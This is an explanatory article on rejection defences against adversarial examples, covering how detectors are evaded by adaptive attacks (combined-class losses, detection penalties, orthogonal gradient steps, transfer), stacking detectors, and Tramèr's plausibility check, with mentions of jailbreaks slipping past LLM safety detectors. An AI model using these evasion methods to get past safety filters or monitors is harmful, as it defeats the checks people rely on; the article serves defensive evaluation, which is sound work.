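# Why rejection defences against adversarial attacks keep being broken, and how they should be tested

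## What is a rejection defence, and what does it promise?

A rejection defence is a rule that scores each input to a machine-learning model and refuses the input when the score crosses a threshold. It works alongside a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as a program that names the animal in a photograph. An ordinary classifier returns a label for every input, however strange. A rejection defence lets the system refuse instead, and a person or a slower system can then handle the refused input. Researchers also call such a rule a detector, and the usual names for language models are filter and guardrail.

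### Adversarial examples and how attackers find them

Most of these defences exist because of adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered so that a model gets them wrong, usually by a change too small for a person to notice. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported the effect in deep neural networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the change to an image that most increased the network's prediction error, and found that a "hardly perceptible" one could make the network misclassify it. The same change could also fool a second network trained on different data. Researchers call this transferability, and it matters to attackers who cannot inspect the model they want to fool. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) notes that on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the eye could not tell the altered pictures from the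 originals.

The last layer of a ten-class classifier produces ten raw scores, called logits. The softmax function turns them into ten positive numbers that add up to one, which people read as probabilities. The label is the class with the largest probability, and the model's confidence is that probability. An attacker may want any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or a particular wrong label (a targeted attack).

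The size of a change to an image depends on how it is measured. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, list three common distances between images. L0 counts the pixels that differ. L2 is the straight-line distance, with each image treated as a long list of pixel values. L∞ is the largest change to any single value. These distances can differ widely for the same change. In a 28 by 28 greyscale image with values between 0 and 1, turning one pixel from black to white gives a distance of 1 on all three measures, while shifting every pixel by 0.03 gives an L0 of 784, an L2 of 0.84 and an L∞ of 0.03. A robustness figure therefore means little without a named distance and a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes, a common budget is an L∞ of 8/255. Image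 files store brightness as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so this budget lets each value move by at most eight steps.

Attackers rarely search by trial and error. For any input to a neural network one can compute the gradient, a list of slopes that shows how the loss (a number for how wrong the output is) would change if each pixel moved a little. Training uses gradients to adjust the model's parameters so that the loss falls. An attacker leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the input so that the loss rises. The standard method of this kind is projected gradient descent, for which researchers usually cite *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). Kato, Cui and Fukuhara (2020), in *ATRO*, write its update rule, in slightly simplified notation, as

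δₙ₊₁ = Proj( δₙ + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(x + δₙ, y) ) )

Here x is the original input, y its correct label, δₙ the change after n steps, L the loss and α the step size. Each step moves every pixel by α in whichever direction raises the loss. If the result is outside the budget, Proj moves it back inside. The fast gradient sign method, an older and weaker attack, takes a single step of size ε from the original image.

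Carlini and Wagner turned the problem round in an earlier paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). Their attack has no fixed budget. It looks for the nearest image x′ that receives a chosen wrong label t, by minimising a distance plus a constant times a loss:

‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′), where ℓ(x′) = max( M(x′) − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

Z(x′)ₜ is the logit of the target class and M(x′) is the largest of the other logits, so ℓ drops below zero once the target class has the largest logit. The constant c sets the weight of ℓ relative to the distance from the original image. If c is too small, the image barely changes and keeps its label, and if c is too large, the image ends up far from the original, so the attacker finds a good value by binary search. The number κ sets how far the target logit should exceed the others. At κ = 0 it is only just the largest, and a larger κ produces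 an image that the model misclassifies with high confidence.

### The option to refuse

Engineers used refusal long before these attacks existed. In the 1950s, C. K. Chow of the Burroughs Corporation worked on machines that read printed characters on cheques and similar documents. Worn or smudged print made some characters ambiguous, and misreading a digit was usually worse than having to check it again. Chow's 1957 design had one channel for each character and an extra channel for rejection. In a second paper, published in 1970, he worked out the trade-off between errors and refusals. The collection *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977) reprints both papers.

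Chow's rule minimizes the average penalty when a correct answer has a penalty of 0, a wrong answer has a penalty of 1, and a refusal has a smaller penalty r. If the most likely class has probability p, answering has an average penalty of 1 − p, so refusing is better exactly when p is below 1 − r. With r at 0.1, the machine should refuse every character whose most likely reading has a probability below 90%. Chow showed that the error rate under this rule can never exceed r, but also noted that the machine would have read some of the refused characters correctly.

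All of this assumes the probabilities are correct. Chow conceded that a realistic estimate of the noise was usually hard to obtain. But noise such as smudged ink is accidental, whereas an attacker deliberately picks the change that makes the computed probabilities wrong.

Researchers returned to rejection because attempts to classify adversarial examples correctly had gone badly. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner knew of no defence that could do this, and they gave that as the reason recent work had turned to detection. Adversarial training, in which the developer trains the model on attacked inputs generated afresh during training, later became the main exception, but its success was partial. Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, reported that the best such models of the time struggled to exceed 67% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10.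 Detection looked easier because the system only has to detect an attack and need not recover the right label. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, records that most researchers held this view, but the theorem in the same paper puts it in doubt.

In general, a classifier with a reject option computes a score s(x) for the input x, outputs the label if s(x) is at least t, and otherwise outputs "don't know". Chow's rule is the special case in which the score is the largest class probability and t is 1 − r. This rule gives an ordinary classifier little protection against attacks, because standard models tend to give high confidence to attacked images too. Pang and colleagues took a CIFAR-10 model with standard training and set a confidence threshold that refused at most 5% of the inputs it classified correctly. Under projected gradient descent,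 accuracy was 0.22% without the threshold and 0.18% with it.

Designers of detectors have therefore looked for other scores. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes refusals due to ambiguity, where the model cannot reliably tell the classes apart, from refusals due to novelty, where the input is unlike anything in the training data. It places adversarial examples under novelty. A detector can be a separate filter in front of the classifier, use the classifier's outputs or internal values, or be part of the classifier, for instance as an extra class that means "adversarial".

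Designers must also choose what to refuse. Pang and colleagues prefer to refuse inputs that the model is likely to get wrong, whether or not anyone has tampered with them, because an attacked image that the model still labels correctly does no harm. Adversarially trained models on CIFAR-10 still label more than half of attacked images correctly.

### Setting the threshold

Whichever score a detector uses, its developer has to choose the threshold t, usually by fixing the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless inputs that the detector rejects. Suppose a developer has 10,000 harmless images and will tolerate a rate of 1%. The developer scores them all and places t just above the hundredth-lowest score, so that the detector rejects 100 images and passes 9,900. The developer then runs one known attack on 1,000 other images and scores the results. If 950 of them fall below t, the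 true-positive rate, which is the share of attacks in this test set that the detector rejects, is 95%.

A reader needs both rates. Carlini and Wagner point out that a detector with "60% accuracy" could be very useful, if it never rejects a natural image, or useless, if it rejects a great many. They recommend reporting at least the true-positive rate at 1% false positives. (Some papers swap the terms. For Pang and colleagues a "true positive" is a correctly classified input that the system accepts.)

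Even together, the two rates leave much unknown, because the 95% applies only to the attack used in the test. Carlini and Wagner examined a detector that runs the network 30 times with random parts switched off and rejects the input if its measure of variation in the outputs exceeds 0.02. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it rejected 96% of the examples from two simple attacks, with fewer than 1% false positives. It rejected 75% of the examples from their own stronger attack, which made no attempt to evade the detector.

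Attackers can also try more than once. If one attempt in twenty passes and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries fourteen times has a better than even chance of getting through. The proportion of attacks among the inputs matters too. If 100 of a million inputs are attacks, this detector would reject 95 attacks and about 10,000 harmless inputs, so fewer than one rejection in a hundred would be correct. Neither rate measures how many of the 9,900 accepted images were labelled correctly.

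### What the attacker knows

The largest gap in the 95% figure concerns the attacker's knowledge. Carlini and Wagner test every detector against three attackers.

The zero-knowledge attacker does not know about the detector and attacks the classifier alone. This is a static attack, meaning one that does not take the defence into account. The worked example above covers only this kind of attack.

The limited-knowledge attacker knows the detector's type and training method, but not its parameters or exact training data. This attacker can train a substitute on similar data, attack the substitute, and count on the attack transferring to the real detector. Carlini and Wagner call this the black-box case, though many authors reserve that term for attackers who can only send inputs and see outputs. When the detector is separate from the classifier, Carlini and Wagner let this attacker see the classifier's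 parameters, so that the test measures only what the detector adds.

A perfect-knowledge attacker has the parameters of both the classifier and the detector (white-box access) and searches for an input that fools both at once. An attack designed with knowledge of how the defence works is called an adaptive attack.

Testers can sometimes skip tests because the three attackers are ordered by difficulty. A detector that fails against the zero-knowledge attacker will fail against the other two, and one that withstands the perfect-knowledge attacker will also withstand the limited-knowledge one. The limited-knowledge test is therefore informative only when the detector stops the zero-knowledge attacker but fails against the perfect-knowledge one.

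### Robust accuracy with detection

To compare defences, one needs a single number that covers wrong labels, missed attacks and false alarms. Tramèr supplies it. Write f(x) for the output of the whole system, y for the correct label and ⊥ for a refusal. The system fails on an input x if either of these holds:

- f(x) ≠ y, so the system gets the unaltered input wrong;
- some altered input x̂ within distance ε of x gives an f(x̂) that is neither y nor ⊥.

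The expected share of failures is the robust risk with detection, and one minus that share is the robust accuracy with detection. A single change within the budget that gets a wrong answer past the detector is enough for a failure, however many other changes the detector would have rejected. A rejection defence therefore promises that, within the budget, the user gets either the right answer or a refusal.

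Under Tramèr's definition, refusing an altered input counts as a success, but refusing a clean one counts as an error because ⊥ is not the correct label. A system that refuses everything therefore scores zero. If refusing clean inputs were not an error, that useless system would be the best possible defence. A system can still refuse every slightly altered copy of an input without being penalised, even copies that differ only through harmless noise, so a developer who expects noisy inputs has to measure false positives on those separately.

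When a paper reports only error rates, Tramèr bounds the robust risk by adding the false-positive rate, the share of attacks missed, and the error rate on clean inputs. If the classifier in the worked example mislabels 5% of clean images, the sum is 1% + 5% + 5% = 11%, which suggests a robust accuracy of at least 89%. This bound holds only if the 5% miss rate is for the worst allowed change to each image. The developer measured that rate with one known attack, and a better attack can only raise it.

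## Why does a rejection rule become one more target?

A rejection defence gives the attacker a second condition to meet. To fool a classifier alone, the attacker needs an input that is within the allowed distance ε of the original (set B) and that the classifier labels wrongly (set W). If the defence adds a detector, the input must also be one that the detector accepts (set A). The defence fails on that original exactly when at least one input belongs to all three sets.

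A high true-positive rate does not rule out such an input, because it covers only the attacks in the test set. Those attacks usually come from the same existing algorithms the developer fitted the detector to, so the rate is weak evidence about the rest of W. Existing algorithms also produce inputs with peculiarities that an attack does not need. Projected gradient descent keeps raising the loss, so its results tend to have abnormally high confidence. Attacks that minimise the change stop just past the border between two classes, so their results lie closer to it than ordinary images usually do. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, call it a "common misconception" that such peculiarities can expose every adversarial example.

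Sometimes an attacker can weaken a detector just by switching to a different attack algorithm. In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) proposed a detector that reads the classifier's inner layers. When Carlini and Wagner rebuilt it, it caught 99% of the examples from two simple attacks. Against their own stronger attack, which they had not adapted to evade the detector, the best version they could train caught 81% and rejected 28% of harmless images.

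The attacker also has the advantage of moving second. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) stress this about their own detector in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*. The detector scores how far a language model's internal activity departs from its activity on safe text. On one model, an unsafe input scored higher than a safe one in about 94% of random pairs. Yet at its deployment threshold the detector flagged none of 50 jailbreak attempts, even though the attack algorithm did not use the detector's score. The 94% measures how well the score ranks a fixed set of inputs, but an attacker can change an input until it falls on the safe side of the threshold.

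An attacker can usually optimise against a detector's score. Most detectors are neural networks, or formulas applied to a network's outputs or internal values, so their scores have gradients with respect to the input. The method used to find inputs that the classifier mislabels can therefore also find inputs with low detector scores. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, attacked four standard scores this way on three image datasets. Two scores use the classifier's outputs and two use its internal values. With thresholds meant to refuse about 5% of harmless images, the detectors accepted 97% to 100% of the successful attacks.

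### One classifier with an extra class

To fool both models at once, Carlini and Wagner merged them into a single classifier with an extra class that means "adversarial". Let Z_F(x)₁ to Z_F(x)ₙ be the classifier's logits for n classes. Let Z_D(x) be the detector's score, shifted so that a score above zero means rejection. The combined function G has n + 1 outputs:

G(x)ᵢ = Z_F(x)ᵢ, for i from 1 to n

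G(x)ₙ₊₁ = (Z_D(x) + 1) · max Z_F(x)

For example, a classifier with three classes might output the logits (2, 5, 1). If the detector score is +0.4, the extra class gets a logit of (1 + 0.4) × 5 = 7. This is the largest of the four logits, so the system labels the input "adversarial" and rejects it. If the detector score is −0.2, the extra class gets (1 − 0.2) × 5 = 4, which is less than 5, so the system accepts the input as class 2.

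The construction works only if the largest logit is positive. With logits (−3, −1, −4) and a detector score of +0.4, the extra class gets −1.4. This is less than class 2's logit of −1, so G outputs class 2 even though the detector rejects the input. An attacker can avoid the problem by adding the same large constant to every logit, which changes neither the label nor the softmax probabilities.

The attacker can now run an ordinary attack on G, lowering the loss ℓ (the largest rival value minus the target's) until it drops below zero. In the example, if the target is class 2 and the detector score is +0.4, ℓ is 7 − 5 = 2, and it cannot drop below zero until the detector score does. If the target is class 1, ℓ starts at 7 − 2 = 5. Once the detector score is negative, class 2 becomes the strongest rival, and the attack continues until class 1 overtakes it. The same loss therefore covers both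 conditions, evading the detector and reaching the target class.

Multiplying by the largest logit keeps the extra value on roughly the same scale as the others. Otherwise, ℓ could vary by several orders of magnitude, and no value of c, the weight of ℓ against distance, would work well. Carlini and Wagner tried the method on a separate network that Gong, Wang and Ku had trained to tell attacked digits from originals. Every attack succeeded, at an average L2 distance of 2.31, compared with 2.05 for an unprotected network.

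### A penalty for detection

An attacker can also leave the two models separate and add a penalty for detection to the loss. Metzen and colleagues described such an attacker when they introduced their detector. Their "dynamic adversary" maximises

(1 − σ) · J_cls + σ · J_det

where J_cls is the classifier's loss on the correct label, J_det is the detector's loss on the verdict "adversarial", and σ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the balance.

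Carlini and Wagner used a penalty to attack Feinman and colleagues' detector, which estimates how typical an image's internal values are of its class. The penalty reaches zero only when the altered image looks more typical than half of the training images. The attack is therefore designed to place images well inside the accepted region. A threshold strict enough to catch them would also reject about half of harmless images. Carlini and Wagner ran the attack in two stages, first altering an image until it got a wrong label and then removing the signs of attack, so that each stage could have its own constant c. The attack succeeded on MNIST, but at an average distance of 3.81, where people begin to notice the change.

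The weight of a penalty is hard to choose. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, write the usual loss as L(f) + λg, where L(f) is the classifier's loss on the target label and g is the detector's score. If λ is too small, the classifier mislabels the image but the detector rejects it. If λ is too large, the detector easily accepts the image but the classifier still labels it correctly, because the attacker has used the perturbation budget on a condition that was already met, which they call perturbation waste. The right λ may also change during a single search.

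Their attack works on one condition at a time. Each step lowers the classifier's loss if the classifier does not yet assign the target label, and lowers the detector's score otherwise. The two gradients often point in nearly opposite directions, so each step undoes the previous one. A second version of the attack therefore removes the part of each step that lies along the other model's gradient.

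Detectors are also likely to be vulnerable because images have so many dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so at any point there are 3,071 independent directions in which a small step leaves the detector's score almost unchanged. Unless the classifier's gradient lies exactly along the detector's, some of these directions still move the image towards the target label. This reasoning applies only to small steps and smooth scores, and it does not guarantee that the attacker reaches the target label before the budget runs out.

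### Tightening the threshold

The simplest way to repair a broken detector is to make it reject more images. Bryniarski and colleagues tested this on four published detectors, counting an attack as successful only if the detector accepted the image and the classifier gave it the wrong label the attacker had chosen. With perturbations limited to 0.01 in L∞, their better attack on each detector succeeded between 83% and 100% of the time at a false-positive rate of 5%, and between 44% and 93% of the time at a rate of 50%. With the more common limit of about 8/255, it succeeded between 62% and 98% of the time at the 50% false-positive rate.

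A stricter threshold does stop some attacks, but it also rejects more clean inputs than most users would accept. A system that rejects half of clean inputs cannot have a robust accuracy with detection above 50%, even if it stops every attack.

For some scores the trade-off is much worse. In Vashagh and Razavi-Far's tests on CIFAR-10, the four standard detectors rated attacked images as more normal than harmless ones. When an attacked image was paired at random with a harmless one, the attacked image had the more suspicious score at most about 3% of the time. A threshold that rejected half of these attacks would therefore also reject more than nine in ten harmless images.

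### Keeping the detector secret

A developer can hide the detector's parameters. Metzen and colleagues noted that a system often has to show users the classifier's prediction but can more easily keep the detector's exact score private. An attacker who doesn't know the parameters can still attack a substitute model and hope that the same inputs fool the real system.

Carlini and Wagner tested whether attacks on one protected model also work on another. They split the training data in half, trained a protected model on each half, and tried images altered to fool the first model on the second. Against a defence by Grosse and colleagues, which adds an "adversarial" class to the classifier, 98% of the attacks transferred. The altered images were an average distance of 5.3 from the originals, compared with 5.1 when neither model had a defence.

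When the attacker knew the classifier, 84% of the MNIST adversarial examples that fooled one copy of Metzen and colleagues' detector also fooled a second copy. Aiming for higher confidence raised this to 98% but increased the examples' average distance from the original images by 28%. For the detector based on typical internal values, an attacker with only 5% of the training data did as well as one with full access.

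These attackers had good copies because they knew the design and the training method and had data from the same source. Tramèr and colleagues warn that transfer attacks need a substitute very similar to the target, and that even the best of them typically succeed less than half the time. Keeping the whole design secret can therefore make an attack harder while the secrecy lasts.

How close the copy has to be depends on the detector. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) concerns detectors that compress and rebuild an image with a network called an autoencoder, then use the rebuilding error to judge whether an AI system made the image. The attacks worked whether or not the defender used the same autoencoder as the attacker. Hiding the choice of autoencoder gave little protection because the detectors' shared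 method was vulnerable.

*TriShieldRAG* (2026) describes a layered defence for a language model that answers from retrieved documents. The detectors in its outer layer have fixed, published thresholds, so an attacker who had read the specification could defeat them without any other tools.

### Stacking detectors

The remaining repair, which has some evidence in its favour, is to run several detectors and reject an input if any of them does. *Unity is strength* (2021) compared detectors on the same attacks and found that their detections overlapped heavily, but that a substantial number of attacks were caught by only one of two detectors. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that several signals with independent mechanisms are harder to evade than one stronger signal, because the attacker must get past all of them at once.

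The first difficulty is false positives. Suppose ten detectors each refuse 1% of harmless inputs, and their mistakes are independent. A harmless input passes all ten with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904, so the stack refuses about 9.6% of harmless inputs. To keep the total at 1%, each detector can refuse only 1 − 0.99^(1/10), or about 0.1%. The total is lower if the detectors tend to refuse the same harmless inputs, but then the developer has to measure the overlap.

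Loosening the thresholds lets more attacks through each detector. The stack accepts only inputs that all ten detectors accept, but at a fixed total false-positive rate, this set may be no smaller than the set a single strict detector would accept. Tramèr and colleagues found this effect in a detector that tests an image with random noise. When it used ten kinds of noise instead of one, looser thresholds cut its detection of one attack from 17% to 10%. Without such loosening, false alarms can make a stack useless. When Carlini and Wagner trained a chain of detectors by Li and Li to catch their own attack, it rejected 92% of harmless images on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10.

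The second difficulty is that miss rates do not multiply when an attacker searches for inputs that all the detectors miss. Three detectors that each miss 5% of attacks would together miss only one in 8,000 if their misses were independent. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) broke a combination of three detectors, those of Gong, Metzen, Feinman and their colleagues, with little change to the search. They took the largest of the three scores as Z_D, which is below zero only when all three detectors accept, then put Z_D into G and ran the usual attack. On CIFAR-10, the L2 distance needed rose from 0.11 without a defence to 0.18 with all three detectors, which was still too small to see.

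Attacks made for one detector sometimes fool another, which makes the attacker's task easier. He et al. found that attacks made for Gong's or Metzen's detector alone also fooled Feinman's more than 90% of the time, but attacks made for Feinman's fooled the other two only about 20% of the time. Detectors can therefore differ in what they catch, and an attacker may need to target each one explicitly. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), which combines two scores from a network's layers, describes an attack that does this by combining the classifier's loss with a weighted penalty for each score. Each score was generally weakest when the attack targeted it directly, which suggests that combining the scores helped.

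### When no attack gets through

This argument does not prove that every attack succeeds. An attack can fail because B, W and A have no input in common, or because the attacker's search does not find one. The two cases look the same in a table of results.

Carlini and Wagner saw this difference when they attacked the detector that runs a network 30 times with random parts switched off. When they attacked it through G, it still caught 60% of the examples. The problem was the loss, because the detector's measure of variation uses softmax probabilities, which vary so widely in size that no constant c worked. They then changed the loss and looked for an image that many fixed copies of the network, each with different parts switched off, would all give the target label. This improved search succeeded 98% of the time against the same detector.

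Low attack success rates in other papers leave the same doubt. *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports that fewer than 7% of images from an attack on the combined model G fooled both the classifier and the detector, but suggests that G gave the attack a weaker gradient. In *Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics* (2023), an attack that treated "detected" as an extra class turned 16.5% of 1,700 detected attacks into undetected ones. A penalty attack had a 14% success rate on another network. The detector was a random forest, a collection of decision trees with no useful gradient, and the paper acknowledges that an attack designed for random forests would probably do better.

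The common set is truly empty only if the classifier labels everything in B correctly, which leaves the detector nothing to catch, or the detector rejects every input in B that gets a wrong label. The second is plausible only if the changes that produce a wrong label also raise the detector's score, so that the attacker cannot lower the score without losing the wrong label. A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within the budget succeeds on a given input. Without a proof, the best evidence is that a strong attack has stopped making progress. Tramèr and colleagues lowered the robust accuracy of one system of specially trained detectors from 55% to 37%, and thought it unlikely that they could lower it much further.

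Limits on the attacker can help as well. Some detectors for black-box systems record past queries and refuse inputs that resemble them, because an attacker who can only send inputs has to try many similar versions. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports that an adaptive attack beat such a detector only by adding a lot of noise. If the noise exceeds the budget, that attack has failed, but other attacks might need less. A detector can also rely on evidence that the attacker cannot easily change, such as where a document came from, which *Beyond Pattern Matching* lists among the properties that survive adaptive attacks.

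Developers can also try to shrink the common set by training the detector on attacks aimed at it, as Metzen and colleagues proposed. Vashagh and Razavi-Far did this with a second network that checks the classifier's label. Under direct attack with the L∞ budget used in training, it accepted 51% to 57% of the successful attacks, whereas the four standard scores accepted nearly all of them. On CIFAR-10, removing this training raised the share from about 54% to almost 100%. But under an L2 attack not included in training, the full version accepted about 95% on two of the three datasets and 38% on the third. On CIFAR-10, the L2 attack allowed larger changes as well as a different kind of change. Its budget was 3.0, whereas an L∞ change of 8/255 to every value of an image has an L2 distance of only 1.74.

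## Is detecting an attack easier than classifying it correctly?

Detection is easier than correct classification, as most researchers expected, but only by a factor of two in the perturbation budget if computing time does not matter. Tramèr proved this by showing that a detector robust at distance ε can be turned into a classifier robust at ε/2, and vice versa.

Tramèr compares two imaginary defences for CIFAR-10. Defence A is an ordinary classifier with 90% robust accuracy at an L∞ budget of 4/255. Defence B can also refuse inputs, and has 90% robust accuracy with detection at 8/255. When the paper appeared, the best classifier trained without extra data reached about 79% at 4/255, so most readers would have doubted A. They had no comparable record for detectors, so they had less reason to doubt B, even though the two claims are equally strong by the theorem.

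### From a detector to a classifier

Suppose the detector f_det either labels an input or refuses it, and d is the distance between two inputs. The new classifier f_clf receives an input x̂, which an attacker may have altered, and works in two steps:

1. Run f_det on x̂. If it gives a label, output that label.
2. If it refuses, search for an input x′ within ε/2 of x̂ that f_det accepts, and output the label of x′. If there is no such input, output a random label.

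In a simple example, inputs are single numbers, and the original input is 0, whose correct label is "cat". The detector labels everything between −3 and 3 "cat", refuses everything else up to a distance of 8, and labels some inputs beyond that "dog", so it is robust at distance ε = 8. If an attacker who can move the input by up to 4 submits x̂ = 4, the detector refuses it. The classifier then searches within 4 of x̂, from 0 to 8, where every accepted input is labelled "cat". If the attacker could submit x̂ = 5, the search would run from 1 to 9 and might find a "dog" at 8.5, so the classifier is robust only up to half the detector's distance.

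The general proof shows that whenever the classifier fails on an original x, the detector fails on it too. Suppose f_clf gives a wrong label to some x̂ within ε/2 of x. There are three ways this can happen:

- The detector accepted x̂ and gave it the wrong label. Since x̂ is within ε of x, the detector fails on x.
- The detector refused x̂, and the search found an accepted input x′ with a wrong label. By the triangle inequality (going from one point to another directly is never longer than going through a third), d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε. The detector therefore accepts a wrongly labelled input within ε of x, and fails on x.
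- The detector refused every input within ε/2 of x̂, so the classifier guessed. One of those inputs is x itself. Refusing a clean input counts as an error, so the detector fails on x.

The classifier's robust risk at ε/2 is therefore no higher than the detector's robust risk at ε. The classifier's clean accuracy is also no lower than the detector's, because it copies the detector's label whenever the detector gives one.

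The same relation holds for error-correcting codes. Suppose a sender transmits 0 as 00000 and 1 as 11111. The receiver can detect up to four flipped bits, because it takes five flips to turn one valid word into the other. It can correct up to two by choosing the nearest valid word. If it receives 00011, it chooses 00000, which is two flips away, over 11111, which is three away. If four flips turn 00000 into 01111, the receiver can still detect an error but would wrongly correct the word to 11111. In Tramèr's construction, the clean image corresponds to the valid word, and the search for a nearby accepted input corresponds to the correction.

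### From a classifier to a detector

For the converse, the detector accepts an input x̂ only if the classifier gives the same label to every input within ε/2 of x̂. Suppose ε is 8 and a classifier on the number line labels everything from −4 to 4 "cat" and everything else "dog". The classifier is robust at distance 4 from the original input, 0. The detector accepts 0 because every input from −4 to 4 has the same label. It rejects 8 because the range from 4 to 12 contains both labels, and it accepts inputs labelled "dog" only when they are more than 8 away from 0.

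The proof starts from an input x̂ within ε of x that the detector accepts and labels wrongly. The classifier must then give that wrong label to everything within ε/2 of x̂, including the point halfway between x and x̂. That point is also within ε/2 of x, so the classifier is not robust at x. Tramèr states both theorems for any metric, but this second proof only works if a halfway point exists. For L2 and L∞, the average of the two images is such a point.

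This conversion lowers clean accuracy because the detector rejects any clean input that has a differently labelled neighbour within ε/2. The detector's clean accuracy therefore equals the classifier's robust accuracy. For example, a classifier with 95% clean accuracy and 60% robust accuracy would become a detector with only 60% clean accuracy.

The factor of two can still be valuable. In Tramèr's comparison, the best CIFAR-10 classifier scored 59% at 10/255 and 44% at 13/255. The detector built from it would score 59% at 20/255, where the classifier would score 44% or less.

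Some limits on classifiers also apply to detectors. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, for certain artificial tasks, any classifier with high clean accuracy must have low robust accuracy at some budget ε. Any detector with high clean accuracy must then have low robust accuracy with detection at 2ε. (Tramèr's paper prints this budget as ε/2, but the theorem gives 2ε.) Proofs that a robust classifier would take too long to compute do not extend to detectors, because the classifier in the theorem may be extremely slow.

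### Checking published detectors

Tramèr proposes using the theorem as a plausibility check, by comparing a detector's reported result at budget ε with the results of the best classifiers at ε/2. If the detector implies a far better classifier than any known one, either its developers have made an unnoticed breakthrough in classification or their result is wrong. Tramèr likens this to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's advice to distrust a claimed mathematical breakthrough if its method seems to prove something much stronger that the authors never discuss.

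Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For 12 of them, the implied classifier was better than any known classifier.

For example, the reported results for Miller and colleagues' 2019 detector amount to 75% robust accuracy with detection on CIFAR-10 at an L2 budget of 2.9. These results imply a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at a budget of 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%.

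Raghuram and colleagues (2021) tested their detector with adaptive attacks, but it also failed Tramèr's check. On CIFAR-10, with an L2 budget of 4, the classifier mislabelled 5% of clean images, and the detector missed at most 19% of attacks at a false-positive rate of at most 20%. These error rates imply a robust accuracy with detection of at least 1 − (5% + 19% + 20%) = 56%. The best classifier Tramèr knew of reached a robust accuracy of 10% at a budget of 2. Tramèr concluded that the adaptive attack was probably far from the strongest possible.

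The same detector's result on MNIST is not credible as reported. It missed at most 5% of attacks, again with at most 20% false positives, at an L2 budget of 8.9. But that budget is larger than the average distance between an MNIST image and the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could often replace a handwritten 3 with an ordinary 8. To stop this attack, the detector would have to reject that 8, or classify it as a 3, while still accepting most ordinary 8s as 8s.

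Two detectors did not exceed the state of the art. Roth and colleagues' detector had 66% robust accuracy at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, compared with 79% for the best classifier at 4/255. Jha and colleagues' detector had 30% at 2/255 on ImageNet, compared with 55% for the best classifier at 1/255. Staying below the state of the art is not evidence that a detector works, since Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues had already broken Roth's detector in 2020.

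The size of the excess also doesn't reliably show whether a detector is robust. Grosse and colleagues' detector exceeded the best classifier by only four percentage points on MNIST, and Feinman and colleagues' by seven on CIFAR-10, but Carlini and Wagner had defeated both detectors years earlier.

Tramèr chose papers partly for how easily their results could be converted, so the 12 out of 14 figure is not an estimate for detectors in general. Many of the papers had measured detection of only a few fixed attacks, but Tramèr treats their results as estimates of the worst case. The check therefore shows what would follow if the detector worked equally well against every attack within the budget.

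### The same check with current classifiers

Classifiers have improved since then. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models, tests them with AutoAttack, a standard set of white-box and black-box attacks, and also accepts results from adaptive attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the best entries as of July 2026, though the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024.

The leaderboard uses fixed budgets that rarely equal half of a detector's budget. But a model's robust accuracy can only fall as the budget grows, so a score at a smaller budget is an upper limit. This is enough to recheck the detectors of Lee and colleagues, Li and colleagues, Yin and colleagues, and Hendrycks and Gimpel:

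| Detector | Robust accuracy with detection | Budget for the implied classifier | Best classifier at that budget, according to Tramèr | Best on RobustBench, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 81% at L∞ 20/255 | 10/255 | 59% | 75.28% at 8/255 |
| Li and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 80% at L∞ 26/255 | 13/255 | 44% | 75.28% at 8/255 |
| Yin and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 90% at L2 1.7 | 0.85 | 66% | 87.28% at 0.5 |
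| Hendrycks and Gimpel, ImageNet | 76% at L∞ 10/255 | 5/255 | 30% | 62.12% at 4/255 |

All four still imply better classifiers than any on the leaderboard. Lee and colleagues' figure of 81% is at least 5.7 points too high, even when compared with a score measured at a smaller budget.

Ma and Liu's detector had a claimed accuracy under attack of at least 96% on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, which implies a classifier with 96% at 2/255. None of the 98 models in the leaderboard's L∞ category for CIFAR-10 reaches 96% even on clean images. A model trained for a budget as small as 2/255 might do better, since training for a larger one tends to reduce clean accuracy. On ImageNet, the detector's claimed 68% at 2/255 implies a classifier with 68% at 1/255, well above the 55% of the best classifier Tramèr used for that budget. But the best current model scores 62.12% at 4/255 and 78.80% on clean images, so it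 may well exceed 68% at 1/255, and the ImageNet claim is no longer clearly extraordinary. The leaderboard can't be used to judge the claim for Miller's detector, because it has no L2 results near 1.45.

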